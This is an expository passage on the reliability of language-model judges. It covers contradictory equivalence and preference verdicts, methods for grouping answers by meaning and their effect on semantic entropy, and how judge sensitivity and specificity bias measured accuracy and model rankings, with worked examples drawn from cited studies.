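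Verdicts can also contradict one another because the quality being compared changes from one comparison to the next. *Evaluating vector-space models of analogy* (2017), a study of how people judge analogies, gives three word pairs as an example: nurse and patient, mother and baby, and frog and tadpole. The first pair matches the second because nurses and mothers both provide care, and the second matches the third because mothers and frogs are both parents. But the first pair is a poor match for the third. Only someone comparing all three pairs would notice that the reason for the match had changed.

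Feng, Wang and colleagues describe a similar fault in preference judging, which they call "situational preference", in which the judge has no fixed principle and improvises one for each pair. When they prompted judges to write their own marking criteria, reversals after a swap fell by 16.1% and violations of a consistent ranking fell by 11.0%. This supports the explanation, but the improvement was modest, which suggests that shifting criteria are only part of the problem or that writing criteria down doesn't fully stop them from shifting.

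The wording of the prompt can also shift the standard. Subasic and colleagues gave judges five versions of the same instructions, after people confirmed that all five described the same task. Agreement across versions, measured by Fleiss' kappa, averaged 0.47 for judges of answer correctness and 0.39 for judges of whether two texts have equivalent content. With unchanged prompts it was 0.89, a fair comparison even though scoring from 1 to 5 makes exact agreement harder. Human annotators given reworded instructions reached 0.80. A study that uses one prompt for reference verdicts and another for pair verdicts, as Madhwal and colleagues do, may therefore produce triads that no single prompt would, even if both prompts are meant to set the same standard.

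### Chains of near-matches

A judge can also contradict itself while applying one standard consistently, if that standard accepts answers that are merely close. Three models asked the colour of a robin's breast might answer "red", "reddish orange" and "orange". A lenient judge matches red with reddish orange and reddish orange with orange, but finds red and orange too far apart.

Kuhn and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in their own method. They call their classifier slightly "soft" because it sometimes accepts pairs that aren't quite equivalent, so the groups it produces may depend on the order of the comparisons. They report that this caused no noticeable problem in practice, because most of the cases they inspected were clear-cut. But their answers were short replies to factual questions, and near-matches are probably more common among longer answers.

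### Vague questions

Suppose the question is "When did the Second World War begin?", the reference answer is "1939", and the two predictions are "1 September 1939", when Germany invaded Poland, and "3 September 1939", when Britain and France declared war. The judge says each prediction matches the reference, because the question seems to ask for a year when the reference gives only a year. It then says the predictions differ from each other, because side by side they seem to be competing dates. Each verdict is reasonable under one reading of the question, but no single reading supports all three. Asking "In which year?" would remove the contradiction without any change to the judge.

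A similar problem arises when language models rank search results. *Contextual Relevance and Adaptive Sampling for LLM-Based Document Reranking* (2025) notes that comparisons become intransitive when a document can be relevant to a query in several valid ways. It also reports that intransitive judgements tend to be more common with smaller models and more subjective tasks.

### When errors are not independent

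The contradiction formulas assume independent errors, and only one of the five causes comes close to meeting that assumption:

| Cause | Does repeating the same call change the verdict? | Are errors independent? |
|---|---|---|
| Random variation | often, on hard pairs | yes, within one question |
| Order | rarely | no: they depend on which answer comes first |
| Shifting standard | rarely | no: they depend on what the pair has in common |
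| Near-matches | rarely | no: they depend on how far apart the answers are |
| Vague question | sometimes | no: they affect many pairs of the same question |

Even if the judge's errors are purely random, the formulas give wrong results when some questions are harder than others. Suppose all three answers agree on each of 100 questions, and the judge's sensitivity is 1 on 90 questions and 0.5 on the other 10. Its average sensitivity is 0.95, for which the formula predicts 13.5 contradictory triads. But only the 10 hard questions can produce any, each with probability 3 × 0.5² × 0.5 = 37.5%, so the expected number is 3.75. Yagubyan's results suggest this kind of unevenness is normal.

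It's possible to work out how far dependence could move the rates if the judge still gets 95% of each kind of pair right:

| True relation | Independent errors | Lowest possible | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| all the same | 13.5% | 0% | 15% |
| two the same | 9.0% | 0% | 10% |
| all different | 0.7% | 0% | 7.5% |

When all three answers mean the same, a 5% error rate produces an average of 0.15 false rejections per triad. If no triad has more than one, 15% of triads contain a single false rejection and are contradictory. If errors always affect all three pairs together, all three verdicts are wrong in 5% of triads, but no triad is contradictory. Independent errors give a rate near the 15% maximum, so dependence between errors can lower the rate far more than it can raise it.

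When all three answers differ in meaning, by contrast, a contradiction requires two false acceptances. These rarely occur together if they are independent, but one vague answer can easily cause both. If R is "George Orwell", A is "Aldous Huxley" and B is "an English novelist", a lenient judge may match B with both R and A while still judging R and A different. The rate of contradictions could then be up to ten times what the formula predicts.

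A researcher therefore can't use the formulas to calculate the judge's error rate from a measured share of contradictory triads. A share of 4% could come from a fairly accurate judge whose errors are independent or from a less accurate one whose errors cluster.

### Evidence from preference judging

Most measurements of contradictory verdicts come from studies that ask which of two responses is better. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) compared responses from sets of three models to the open-ended instructions in AlpacaEval, a common test of chatbots. The judges saw every pair twice in each order, and the researchers averaged the results. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences were non-transitive on 4.0% to 8.5% of instructions, and GPT-3.5-Turbo's on 20.9% to 22.9%. GPT-4-Turbo's rate was highest when the three models were of similar quality. GPT-3.5-Turbo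 showed no such pattern, and the order of the responses affected at least one of its comparisons on more than 96% of instructions.

The order of the answers was only one cause of non-transitive preferences. GPT-4-Turbo's were more common on instructions where order mattered, but some remained where swapping the answers changed none of its preferences. Asking judges to reason step by step reduced the effect of order but increased non-transitivity. Allowing ties increased both.

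Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, counted preference cycles, in which a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Four judges compared eight summaries of each of 30 documents, with no ties allowed. For coherence, only 0.8% to 4.1% of all sets of three summaries formed cycles, but 33% to 50% of documents had at least one. For fluency, one judge produced cycles on 67% of documents. Gupta and Kumar conclude that a low overall rate hides widespread inconsistency.

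Part of this contrast is arithmetic. Eight summaries make 56 sets of three, so even a cycle rate of 0.8%, scattered evenly, would affect about 36% of documents. Llama 3.1 70B had that rate, and its cycles affected a similar share, 33%. Mistral Small's rate of 4.1% would affect about 90% of documents if scattered evenly, but it affected only 50%, so its cycles were concentrated. On the worst document, 30% of the sets were cycles, more than the 25% that coin tosses would produce. Some clustering is expected because one odd verdict can create several cycles, but a rate that high suggests that the judge had almost no stable basis for comparing those summaries.

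Inconsistency rates also depend on how many answers a study checks together. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) counts a set of responses as inconsistent if the verdicts on any three of them conflict. GPT-4o was inconsistent on 11.7% of sets of four and 24.3% of sets of five, and Llama 3.2 3B on 32.4% and 54.7%. A set of five contains ten groups of three, while a set of four contains four, so the larger set has more chances to contain a conflict. The higher rates therefore don't mean that the judges became less reliable. *Aligning with Logic* (2024) likewise notes that preference rankings are harder to keep transitive as the number of items grows.

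### Ties as the closest parallel

Preference verdicts that include ties can contradict one another in the same way as equivalence verdicts, though preference cycles have no counterpart in equivalence judging. If A ties with B and B ties with C, but A beats C, two verdicts of "equal" conflict with one of "unequal", as in a contradictory triad. Wang and colleagues attribute most of the inconsistencies they found to this type.

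*Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026) gives the most detailed breakdown. Six judges compared 200 school reading texts for how easy they were to understand and 200 student essays for quality, seeing each pair in both orders. Depending on the judge and the texts, 3.6% to 29.3% of triads had two ties and one winner. No judge produced a measurable share of full cycles. The share of non-transitive triads had a correlation of 0.928 with the share of verdicts that changed when the order was swapped.

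That correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because Brocai and Becker treated a verdict that changed after a swap as a tie. A judge that is very sensitive to order therefore gets many ties, and this type of triad requires ties. Gemma 3 4B kept its verdict on only 34% of essay pairs and had the highest rate of these triads, 29.3%. Wang and colleagues also recorded conflicting verdicts as ties, so their finding has the same weakness.

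Brocai and Becker argue that many of these triads aren't mistakes. If A is slightly better than B and B slightly better than C, a judge may be unable to tell A from B or B from C and still see that A is better than C. In their data, changed verdicts were concentrated on texts of similar quality, where choosing the wrong winner does little damage to the overall ranking.

### How much applies to equivalence verdicts

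The causes of contradictions in preference judging apply to equivalence judging better than the percentages do. A judge that compares meanings still varies randomly, reads one answer first and may change its standard between pairs. Its errors should also be concentrated on borderline cases, but these are pairs that nearly mean the same thing rather than pairs of equally good responses. "Mexico" and "Peru" are equally good answers to "Name one Spanish-speaking country", so a preference judge may struggle to choose between them, but an equivalence judge should easily tell them apart.

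Brocai and Becker's reassurance about close pairs doesn't apply to disagreement rates either. Confusing two nearly equal texts matters little in a ranking, but every verdict counts equally in a disagreement rate. Wrongly separating "Orwell" from "Eric Arthur Blair" therefore raises the rate as much as wrongly separating two answers that anyone would match.

The two kinds of contradiction also have different chance rates. If coin tosses decided the three verdicts, 2 of the 8 possible patterns (25%) would be preference cycles, while 3 of the 8 (37.5%) would be contradictory equivalence verdicts. A contradiction rate of 10% is therefore further below chance for an equivalence judge than for a preference judge.

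No one seems to have published a count of contradictory triads among language models' equivalence verdicts. Kuhn and colleagues report that they saw no noticeable problem on inspection, but they give no rate. Many studies don't collect the verdicts needed to calculate one. For example, Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin (2026), in *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty*, ask models whether two answers "give the same answer to the question". Like Kuhn and colleagues, they compare each new answer with only one representative of each existing group, so they never collect the verdicts that might contradict the grouping.

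They do use a related check, the share of questions on which one group contains both an answer that matches the reference and one that doesn't. Such a group corresponds to the pattern in which one model's answer is judged right and the other's wrong, yet the two are judged the same. But they decide which answers match the reference by comparing strings, so a group could be mixed because a right answer was worded unexpectedly rather than because the grouping was bad.

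Researchers who already have reference verdicts and pair verdicts on the same questions could count contradictory triads without collecting more verdicts. They would need to leave out questions with several right answers and use one standard for all three verdicts. Repeating some calls unchanged and others with the answers swapped would show how many contradictions come from randomness and how many from the order of the answers.

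## Sorting answers into consistent groups

Many measures are calculated from groups of answers rather than verdicts on pairs. To count how many different answers a model gives to one question, or to find the most common one, a researcher has to put each answer into exactly one group, even when the judge's verdicts contradict one another. Researchers can do this in several ways, which can produce different groups from the same verdicts.

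Suppose a model answers the Orwell question three times:

- A: "Eric Arthur Blair"
- B: "George Orwell"
- C: "Orwell"

The judge matches A with B and B with C, but labels A and C "different". Every possible grouping therefore contradicts at least one verdict. The correct grouping puts all three answers together, but identifying it requires facts about Orwell that the verdicts don't provide.

### One representative per group

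Kuhn and colleagues sort answers one at a time. The first answer starts a group and becomes its representative. Each later answer joins a group if it matches that group's representative, and starts a new group if it matches none. The outcome depends on which answer comes first:

- If A comes first, B matches it and joins. C doesn't match A, so it starts its own group. The result is {A, B}, {C}.
- If B comes first, A and C both match it. The result is {A, B, C}.
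- If C comes first, B joins it and A doesn't. The result is {B, C}, {A}.

(If A and C both come before B, B matches two representatives. The listed results hold if the program then puts B in the older group.) If the order is random, each of the three results has a one-in-three chance. When B comes first, the program never compares A with C, so the contradiction goes unnoticed.

This method can group ten answers with the same meaning in as few as 9 comparisons, while judging every pair takes 45. But the judge has to get all 9 right to put the ten answers in one group. If its sensitivity s is 0.95 and its errors are independent, that happens only 0.95⁹ ≈ 63% of the time.

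Kaur, Samplawski and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing Uncertainty in LLMs to Enhance Reliability in Generative AI*, suspected that comparing a new answer with only one member of a group makes it too easy for the answer to join the wrong group. They instead score the answer by its average match with all the members of a group. Starting a new group scores 0.5/(0.5 + number of existing groups), and the answer goes wherever the score is highest. The order of the answers still matters, though less often. Suppose B matches both A and C, but A and C don't match each other, and a match counts as 1 and a mismatch as 0. If A and B are grouped first, C averages 0.5 with them, which beats the 0.33 for a new group, so all three end up together. But if A and C come first, they start separate groups, and B can join only one of them.

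Kaur and colleagues' uncertainty scores were slightly better than those of Kuhn and colleagues. With GPT-4 marking the answers, the average gain was between 0.2 and 0.7 points out of 100 on a measure of how accurate a model is once it withholds its most uncertain answers. It's hard to say how much of this came from the averaging, because Kaur and colleagues also stopped requiring entailment in both directions and used whichever direction scored higher. This change risks matching a vague answer with different specific ones. "An English novelist" can match both "George Orwell" and "Aldous Huxley", because each name implies it.

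### Transitive closure

Transitive closure treats every match as a link and puts two answers in the same group if any chain of links connects them. In the example, A connects to C through B, so the result is {A, B, C} whatever order the answers come in, despite the "different" verdict on A and C.

Closure therefore tolerates false rejections very well. If ten answers mean the same and s is 0.95, chains of matches will almost certainly connect them all. False matches are much more harmful. If 16 answers form two true groups of eight, 8 × 8 = 64 pairs contain one answer from each group, and a single false match among them merges the two groups. Even if the specificity c is 0.99, the chance of at least one false match is 1 − 0.99⁶⁴ = 47%, assuming independent errors. With representatives, one false match usually misplaces just one answer.

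In large collections, false links can make almost all the matches wrong after closure. *TransClean* describes a small language model trained to match company records from five sources. About 86% of the matches it predicted were right. After closure added all the matches that those predictions implied, only 0.02% were right, because false links had joined huge numbers of unrelated records. With a stronger matcher, the share fell only from 97.7% to 87.5%.

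Groups can collapse into one large group even when every link is correct. Zheng and Xu (2026), in *A Symmetric Layer-Union Audit of Component Collapse in Hierarchical Procedural Corpora*, linked passages with nearly identical text and, separately, passages from the same document. In a collection of government-service documents, the largest group held 1.3% of the passages with text links alone, 1.6% with document links alone, and 98.8% with both. Only two of their six collections collapsed, and they had picked one of those two because they already knew about its collapse. Still, a researcher who pools verdicts from two judge prompts with different standards of sameness takes a similar risk.

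### The fewest verdicts overturned

Correlation clustering uses the "different" verdicts as well as the "same" ones and looks for the grouping that overturns the fewest. Three answers have only five possible groupings to check. The last column gives each verdict an invented confidence: 0.90 for A matching B, 0.95 for B matching C, and 0.60 for A differing from C.

| Grouping | Verdicts overturned | Count | Confidence overturned |
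|---|---|---|---|
| {A, B, C} | A–C | 1 | 0.60 |
| {A, B}, {C} | B–C | 1 | 0.95 |
| {B, C}, {A} | A–B | 1 | 0.90 |
| {A}, {B}, {C} | A–B and B–C | 2 | 1.85 |
| {A, C}, {B} | all three | 3 | 2.45 |

Counting verdicts gives a three-way tie between the same groupings that the representative method produces when the answers come in different orders. Adding up confidence breaks the tie in favour of {A, B, C}, the correct grouping. But if the judge had been 0.97 confident that "Eric Arthur Blair" and "Orwell" differ, this method would have chosen {B, C}, {A}. Weighting by confidence helps only if the judge tends to be less confident when it's wrong.

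Known error rates can also break the tie. Suppose that s is 0.90, c is 0.95 and errors are independent. The chance of these particular verdicts is s²(1 − s) = 8.1% if all three answers mean the same, and sc(1 − c) = 4.3% if only A and B do or only B and C do. If the groupings were equally likely to begin with, {A, B, C} is the best guess, because this judge's false-rejection rate (10%) is higher than its false-match rate (5%). If s and c are equal, the three probabilities are also equal and the tie remains.

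Ties matter less when there are more answers, because each answer has more verdicts to place it. With the two groups of eight and one false match, keeping the groups apart overturns 1 verdict, while merging them overturns 63. With ten answers that mean the same and one false rejection, keeping them together overturns 1 verdict, while splitting off one of the two rejected answers overturns 8. Correlation clustering gets both cases right, but it can take a lot of computation, since ten answers have 115,975 possible groupings and 16 have more than 10 billion. Programs usually use an approximate solution for larger sets, and they still need a verdict on every pair first.

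### Several answers in one prompt

A researcher can avoid pair verdicts by listing all the answers in one prompt and asking the model to sort them into groups by meaning. If the model puts every answer in exactly one group, the result can't contradict itself. In the example, the prompt would include the full pen name that links "Eric Arthur Blair" with "Orwell".

*In-context Clustering-based Entity Resolution with Large Language Models* applies this idea to database records. In an example with eight records, sorting up to four at a time takes 5 calls to the model, while pairwise matching takes 13, even when it skips verdicts that it can infer. Sorting generally worked best with about nine records from four different entities. Results were also better when records of the same entity stood next to each other in the prompt. Which records belong together isn't known in advance, but a rough similarity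 score could give an approximate order.

Larger collections need several prompts, and merging their results can bring contradictions back. The sorting can also be wrong, so the method includes an automatic check that rejects suspicious groupings and redoes them. This check improved one measure of group quality by up to 75% and added about 10% to the running time.

A middle option is to ask about three texts at a time, as Wang and Yang (2025) do in *Cost-Effective Text Clustering with Large Language Models*. Their method, TECL (also known as Cequel), gives the model a multiple-choice question with five options: all three texts belong together, only the first and second do, only the first and third, only the second and third, or none. Separate yes-or-no verdicts on the three pairs could combine in eight ways, but the prompt leaves out the three contradictory combinations, so the model can't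 return a contradictory triad.

Asking about three texts at once gives verdicts on three pairs and includes each text only once. Asking about each pair separately includes each text twice, so Wang and Yang get twice as many verdicts for the same number of tokens by asking about three texts. They tested this on headlines, tweets, forum posts and customer requests, where "same" meant the same topic or purpose. Questions about three texts led to more accurate groups than questions about pairs in all ten comparisons, by 0.2 to 4.1 percentage points. Wang and Yang attribute the improvement to the larger number of verdicts. The experiment doesn't show whether ruling out contradictions also helped, because they didn't compare the two kinds of question with equal numbers of verdicts.

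Verdicts that are consistent within each question can also contradict one another across questions. Wang and Yang choose their triplets so that no two share more than one text, so one answer can put texts 1 and 2 together, another can put 2 and 3 together, and a third can separate 1 from 3. Their final grouping step treats the verdicts as weighted preferences that it may overturn, much as correlation clustering does.

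Forcing a consistent answer also removes a way to detect errors. The model may be just as uncertain, but its three verdicts can no longer contradict one another.

### Semantic entropy

Kuhn and colleagues developed their grouping method to calculate semantic entropy, their measure of a model's uncertainty. Once they have sorted the sampled answers by meaning, they compute

SE = −Σ p(g) ln p(g),

where the sum runs over the groups g and p(g) is the probability that an answer belongs to group g. The unit is the nat, because the logarithm is natural. SE is 0 when all the answers mean the same, and it increases as they spread over more groups.

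Grouping matters because a model may be unsure only about how to word its answer. In one of their examples, a model gives "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The entropy is 0.94 if each string counts as its own group, but 0.33 if the two Paris answers share a group.

Many commercial models don't reveal the probabilities of their answers. A common substitute for p(g) is the share of sampled answers that fall in group g. For the three Orwell answers:

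- {A, B}, {C} has shares of 2/3 and 1/3, so SE = −(2/3) ln(2/3) − (1/3) ln(1/3) = 0.64.
- {A, B, C} has a single share of 1, so SE = 0.

With the representative method, the same answers and verdicts can make the model look certain or quite uncertain, depending only on whether B or A comes first. For comparison, the highest possible value for three answers is ln 3 = 1.10.

Grouping errors can affect other measures too. Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, test several ways of estimating how confident a model should sound. One method uses the share of sampled responses in the largest group, which in the Orwell example is 67% or 100%, depending on the grouping. The researchers then adjust this figure and rewrite the model's response with suitable hedges, such as "probably". A grouping error could therefore change how certain the response sounds.

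Kuhn and colleagues conceded that their matches aren't strictly transitive, but their own inspection and some measurements suggested that this did little harm. On 300 hand-labelled samples from each of two datasets, their classifier was right 92.7% of the time for TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and about 95% of the time for CoQA, whose questions refer to a passage. The answers also fell into few groups, with ten answers to a CoQA question forming an average of 1.27 groups when the model had answered it correctly and 1.77 when it hadn't. With so little variety, there are few chains of matches that could go wrong, though a classifier that accepted too many matches would also produce few groups.

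Errors also mattered less for their purpose. They used semantic entropy to rank questions by how likely the model was to be wrong, and a ranking can stay useful even when individual scores are quite noisy. Simply counting the groups gave an AUROC of 0.79 on TriviaQA, not far below the 0.83 for semantic entropy. Errors matter more to someone who wants to know how many different answers a model really gives, because they can directly change that number.

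The reassurance also depends on the answers making sense. When Kuhn and colleagues raised the sampling temperature to 1.5, many of the answers were meaningless strings of words from the passage. The classifier was right on only 61 of 100 hand-checked cases, and semantic entropy did worse than an ordinary entropy that ignores meaning.

### Automatic groups and human groups

Some researchers group answers by the similarity of their vectors, without a judge. A similarity threshold is symmetric, because A is as close to B as B is to A, but it isn't transitive. Suppose two answers match if the cosine similarity of their vectors is at least 0.9. If B's vector is 25° from A's and 25° from C's, and A's and C's are 50° apart, then B matches both A and C with a score of 0.91, but A and C score 0.64 and don't match. The trained encoder of Hoche and colleagues has the same limitation. Better vectors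 can make such cases rarer, but no threshold below 1 rules them out.

McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, compared both approaches with one annotator's grouping of answers by meaning. GPT-4o-mini answered 131 questions 100 times each. The questions, such as "Name a piece of classical music composed by Ludwig van Beethoven", each had several right answers. Two automatic methods assigned answers to groups one at a time by testing for entailment in both directions, one using GPT-4o-mini and the other a much smaller classifier. The other methods grouped vectors representing the answers. DBSCAN links answers within a chosen radius of one another and follows chains of links through densely packed regions, and HDBSCAN is a version that needs no fixed radius.

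These are the results for questions on which the annotator found more than one group:

| Method | Pair agreement | Normalised mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment, GPT-4o-mini | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| Entailment, small classifier | 0.85 | 0.64 |
| DBSCAN, radius 0.05 | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| DBSCAN, radius 0.15 | 0.66 | 0.27 |
| HDBSCAN | 0.69 | 0.52 |

Pair agreement is the share of answer pairs that the method and the annotator both put in the same group or both put in different groups. Normalised mutual information measures how well the automatic groups predict the human ones, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly).

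Entailment did slightly better than DBSCAN with a small radius, but on a third measure a vector method did best. DBSCAN's radius mattered more than the choice between vectors and entailment. Widening it from 0.05 to 0.15 cut the mutual information from 0.71 to 0.27.

An agreement of 0.84 also means that, on a typical question with 100 answers, about 790 of the 4,950 pairs are grouped wrongly. When the annotator had put all 100 answers in one group, GPT-4o-mini's groups kept only 80% of the pairs together, and the small classifier's kept 89%.

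The comparison uses a single annotator and doesn't include transitive closure or correlation clustering. It also can't show whether the errors came from bad verdicts or from how the program turned verdicts into groups.

### Too few answers

McCabe and colleagues mainly study a different error, which occurs even when the grouping is perfect. A small sample tends to miss some of the meanings a model could produce, so the measured entropy is too low on average. Suppose a model gives two answers with different meanings equally often, so the true entropy is ln 2 = 0.69. Three samples all agree a quarter of the time, which gives an entropy of 0, and otherwise split two to one, which gives 0.64. The measured entropy therefore averages 0.48.

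Sampling more answers reduces this bias, but the usual sample of ten is still small. McCabe and colleagues consider a model whose second most common meaning is half as likely as its most common one, the third a third as likely, and so on. With only five meanings, the rarest would appear an average of 0.88 times in ten answers, so a sample will often miss it.

Their correction first estimates how many meanings exist, including those that haven't appeared. One estimate they build on is the Good–Turing formula, which ecologists use to estimate the number of unseen species:

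estimated meanings = kn/(n − f),

where n is the number of answers, k is the number of groups, and f is the number of groups with just one answer. Many one-off answers suggest that others remain unseen. They then adjust the entropy accordingly. For ten answers from Gemma 2 to biomedical questions, the correction cut the mean squared error from 1.64 to 0.78, measured against the entropy of 100 answers.

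This improvement does not show whether the groups are correct. McCabe and colleagues treated the groups as fixed and used the same classifier throughout, so any systematic grouping error affects the figure for 100 answers as well as the figure for ten. They point out that false splits can raise the entropy, whereas the bias they correct lowers it.

The correction can magnify a false split. Suppose ten answers form two true groups, of six and four. No group has only one answer, so the formula gives 2 × 10/10 = 2 meanings, which is right. If the judge wrongly splits one answer off from the group of four, there are three groups, one of them with a single answer, and the formula gives 3 × 10/9 = 3.3. The stray answer counts as an extra meaning and as evidence of meanings not yet seen. The estimator that McCabe and colleagues propose takes the larger of this figure and one based on entailment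 scores, so it would give at least 3.3.

### Implied matches as a test

The judge can check any matches that closure creates without its approval. *TransClean* uses this idea to clean up record matches. It starts with groups formed by transitive closure and has the matching model judge every pair within a group that it hasn't yet compared. A group with many rejected pairs probably contains a false link.

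To find that link, the method looks for the smallest set of links whose removal would split the group in two. In the example with two groups of eight answers, one false match joins the groups and the other 63 pairs between them have a "different" verdict, so removing the false match is enough to separate them. A person checks some of the suspicious links, the model trains on the corrections, and the process repeats. At the end, the method restores a removed link if the model accepts all the matches that the link would imply.

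On the company records, the stronger matcher predicted 213,000 matches, which implied another 69,000. The same matcher rejected 48,500 of those. With 10,000 checked links, *TransClean* removed 78% of the false matches and 2% of the true ones, raising the share of correct matches from 87.5% to 98.5%. For the weaker matcher, that share rose from 0.02% to 94.7%, but the clean-up also removed 36% of the true matches.

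The checks need to be reliable. Most of these experiments used the dataset's correct labels to simulate a careful human checker. When a small language model supplied the labels instead, results on the company records were only somewhat worse, but on camera listings the clean-up removed 88% of the true matches, and the share of correct matches fell from 67% to 56%.

For a few dozen answers to one question, a researcher can apply the same test by hand. After closure, any group that still contains "different" verdicts is worth checking, starting with groups that would split if a single match were removed.

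### Consistent groups that are wrong

No rule for combining verdicts can recover information that the verdicts don't contain. A lenient judge might match "an English novelist" with both "George Orwell" and "Aldous Huxley", but not match the two names with each other. This is the same pattern of verdicts as for Blair, George Orwell and Orwell. Those three answers belong in one group, but George Orwell and Aldous Huxley have to be in separate groups, and "an English novelist" arguably belongs in a third. A method that uses only the three verdicts, without weights, has to treat both cases alike, so it gets at least one of them wrong.

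Every method misses errors that produce no contradiction. If the judge doesn't connect Orwell's pen name with his real one, then "George Orwell", "Orwell", "Eric Arthur Blair" and "E. A. Blair" form two consistent groups. Representatives, closure and correlation clustering all return those two groups, whatever order the answers are processed in, and overturn no verdicts. The semantic entropy is then 0.69 when it should be 0.

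## How judge errors change measured accuracy and disagreement

Measured rates include a judge's wrong verdicts even when those verdicts don't contradict any others. Their effect on a measured rate depends on the judge's sensitivity and specificity and on the true rate, so the same judge can overrate one model and underrate another.

### Measured accuracy

Let θ be a model's true accuracy. The judge accepts a share s of the correct answers, which make up θ of the total, and wrongly accepts a share 1 − c of the rest, which make up 1 − θ. Adding the two gives

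measured accuracy = sθ + (1 − c)(1 − θ).

For the 200 invented pairs in the first section, with s = 0.90, c = 0.95 and θ = 0.60, the expected share of "same" verdicts is 0.54 + 0.02 = 0.56, which matches the 56% counted there.

Only a correct answer can suffer a false rejection, and only a wrong one can benefit from a false acceptance. Strong models therefore lose most from false rejections, and weak models gain most from false acceptances. The two errors cancel when (1 − s)θ = (1 − c)(1 − θ), which happens at

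θ* = (1 − c) / ((1 − s) + (1 − c)).

A model whose true accuracy is below θ* scores too high, and one above it scores too low. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* gives the example of a judge with s = 0.9 and c = 0.7, which makes θ* 75%. With this judge, a model that is right half the time would score 60%, and one that is right 90% of the time would score 84%.

Judges that compare answers with a reference tend to be strict, which makes θ* very low. It is 17% for the judge of fire-safety answers in Chae and colleagues' study (s = 0.85, c = 0.97), so nearly any useful model would score below its true accuracy. Exact match is the extreme case. When Feng and colleagues tried it on 141 answers, it rejected 48 of the 115 correct ones and accepted none of the 26 wrong ones, so the measured accuracy was 48% when the true accuracy was 82%. A looser rule, which checks whether one text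 contains the other, rejected 19 correct answers and accepted 2 wrong ones, giving a measured accuracy of 70%.

### When two models keep their order

The formula for measured accuracy is a straight line in θ:

measured accuracy = (1 − c) + (s + c − 1)θ.

If the judge has the same s and c for two models, the constant 1 − c cancels when their scores are subtracted, and the measured gap is the true gap multiplied by s + c − 1, a factor called Youden's J. J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that accepts everything. With s = 0.90 and c = 0.95, J is 0.85, so a true gap of 10 points is measured as 8.5. The order of the models does not change as long as J is positive, but a smaller gap takes more questions to distinguish from chance.

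*Judging LLMs on a Simplex* (Vossler, Xia and colleagues, 2025) shows when the true ranking of models can be recovered without human labels. With two labels, such as "correct" and "incorrect", and unlimited questions, one judge is enough if its error rates are the same for every model and it is more likely to reject wrong answers than right ones. If each judge's error rates differ only for its own answers, the ranking can still be recovered with at least two judges and four models.

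The guarantee doesn't hold with three or more labels. Suppose a study gives full credit for a correct answer and half credit for a partly correct one. Model X gets half its answers right and half wrong, which earns 50%. Model Y gets 10% right and 90% partly right, which earns 55%. The judge labels right and wrong answers correctly but calls half the partly right ones wrong, whichever model gave them. X still scores 50%, but Y drops to 32.5% and falls below X, because only Y gave partly right answers.

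### Unequal error rates

Even with two labels, the order can reverse if the judge finds one model's answers harder to match. Take c = 0.98 for both models:

| | True accuracy | s | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 0.90 | 72.0% | 0.4% | 72.4% |
| Model B | 78% | 0.95 | 74.1% | 0.4% | 74.5% |

A is 2 points more accurate than B but scores 2.1 points lower. If s were 0.90 for both, B would score 70.6% and A would lead by 1.8 points. The judge's extra 0.05 of sensitivity on B's answers adds 0.05 × 78 = 3.9 points to B's score, more than twice that lead. Ordinary differences in style could produce such a gap in sensitivity. A might write longer answers or give correct alternatives that the reference list leaves out, and either would raise its rate of false rejections.

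Real comparisons can go wrong by much more. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on two subjects from MMLU-Pro, using two judges:

| Subject | True lead of Gemma | Lead according to Mistral Large | Lead according to Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | +4.8 points | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Mathematics | +0.3 points | −4.6 | −3.8 |

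In biology, Mistral Large had a J of only 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's. Both judges underrated Gemma and overrated Qwen, so the errors added up. These judges are very poor (the one for fire-safety answers had a J of 0.82), and a judge with a good reference answer shouldn't make errors nearly this large. The mathematics result is a stronger warning for ordinary use. There the judges' J values for the two models were close enough that the difference could be due to chance, but the models were almost tied, so even a small difference in error rates could change which one appeared better. Both measured differences between the models were far enough from zero to look statistically significant.

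Error rates differ most predictably when the judge has no reference answer and relies on its own. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, simulated this with multiple-choice answers from 71 models by treating one model's choices as the answer key. Each judge overrated models weaker than itself because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. Models from the judge's own developer gained the most. Judges also underrated models stronger than themselves because they marked right answers wrong on questions they had missed.

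Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that the same set-up can reverse a ranking. Suppose a judge gets 80% of a set of yes-or-no questions right, and its answers are used as the key. Two better models get all of those questions right and some others too, so their true accuracies are 85% and 95%. Each extra question they get right counts as an error because the judge got it wrong. The 85% model differs from the judge on 5% of questions and scores 95%, while the 95% model differs on 15% and scores 85%. With more than two options the reversal need not be complete, but when Dorner and colleagues used Llama 3 70B's answers as the key for ten leading models, the ranking was still badly out of order, although Llama was right on 79% of the questions.

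### How much agreement makes a ranking safe

Studies often defend a judge by its rate of agreement with people. Dorner and colleagues show how little that guarantees. They define the judge's bias for a model as measured accuracy minus true accuracy:

bias = (1 − c)(1 − θ) − (1 − s)θ.

If the bias is the same for every model, it doesn't change the ranking. But a rate of agreement limits only the total number of errors, not their direction. Suppose a judge agrees with people on 95% of each model's answers. The errors could all be false rejections for one model, lowering its score by 5 points, and all be false acceptances for another, raising its score by 5 points. If the first model were truly 10 points ahead, the two would then appear tied. With agreement r, only a true lead larger than 2(1 − r) is certain to appear in the measured scores. Leading models are often 1 or 2 points apart, so a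 researcher would need agreement above 99% on every model to be sure of their order.

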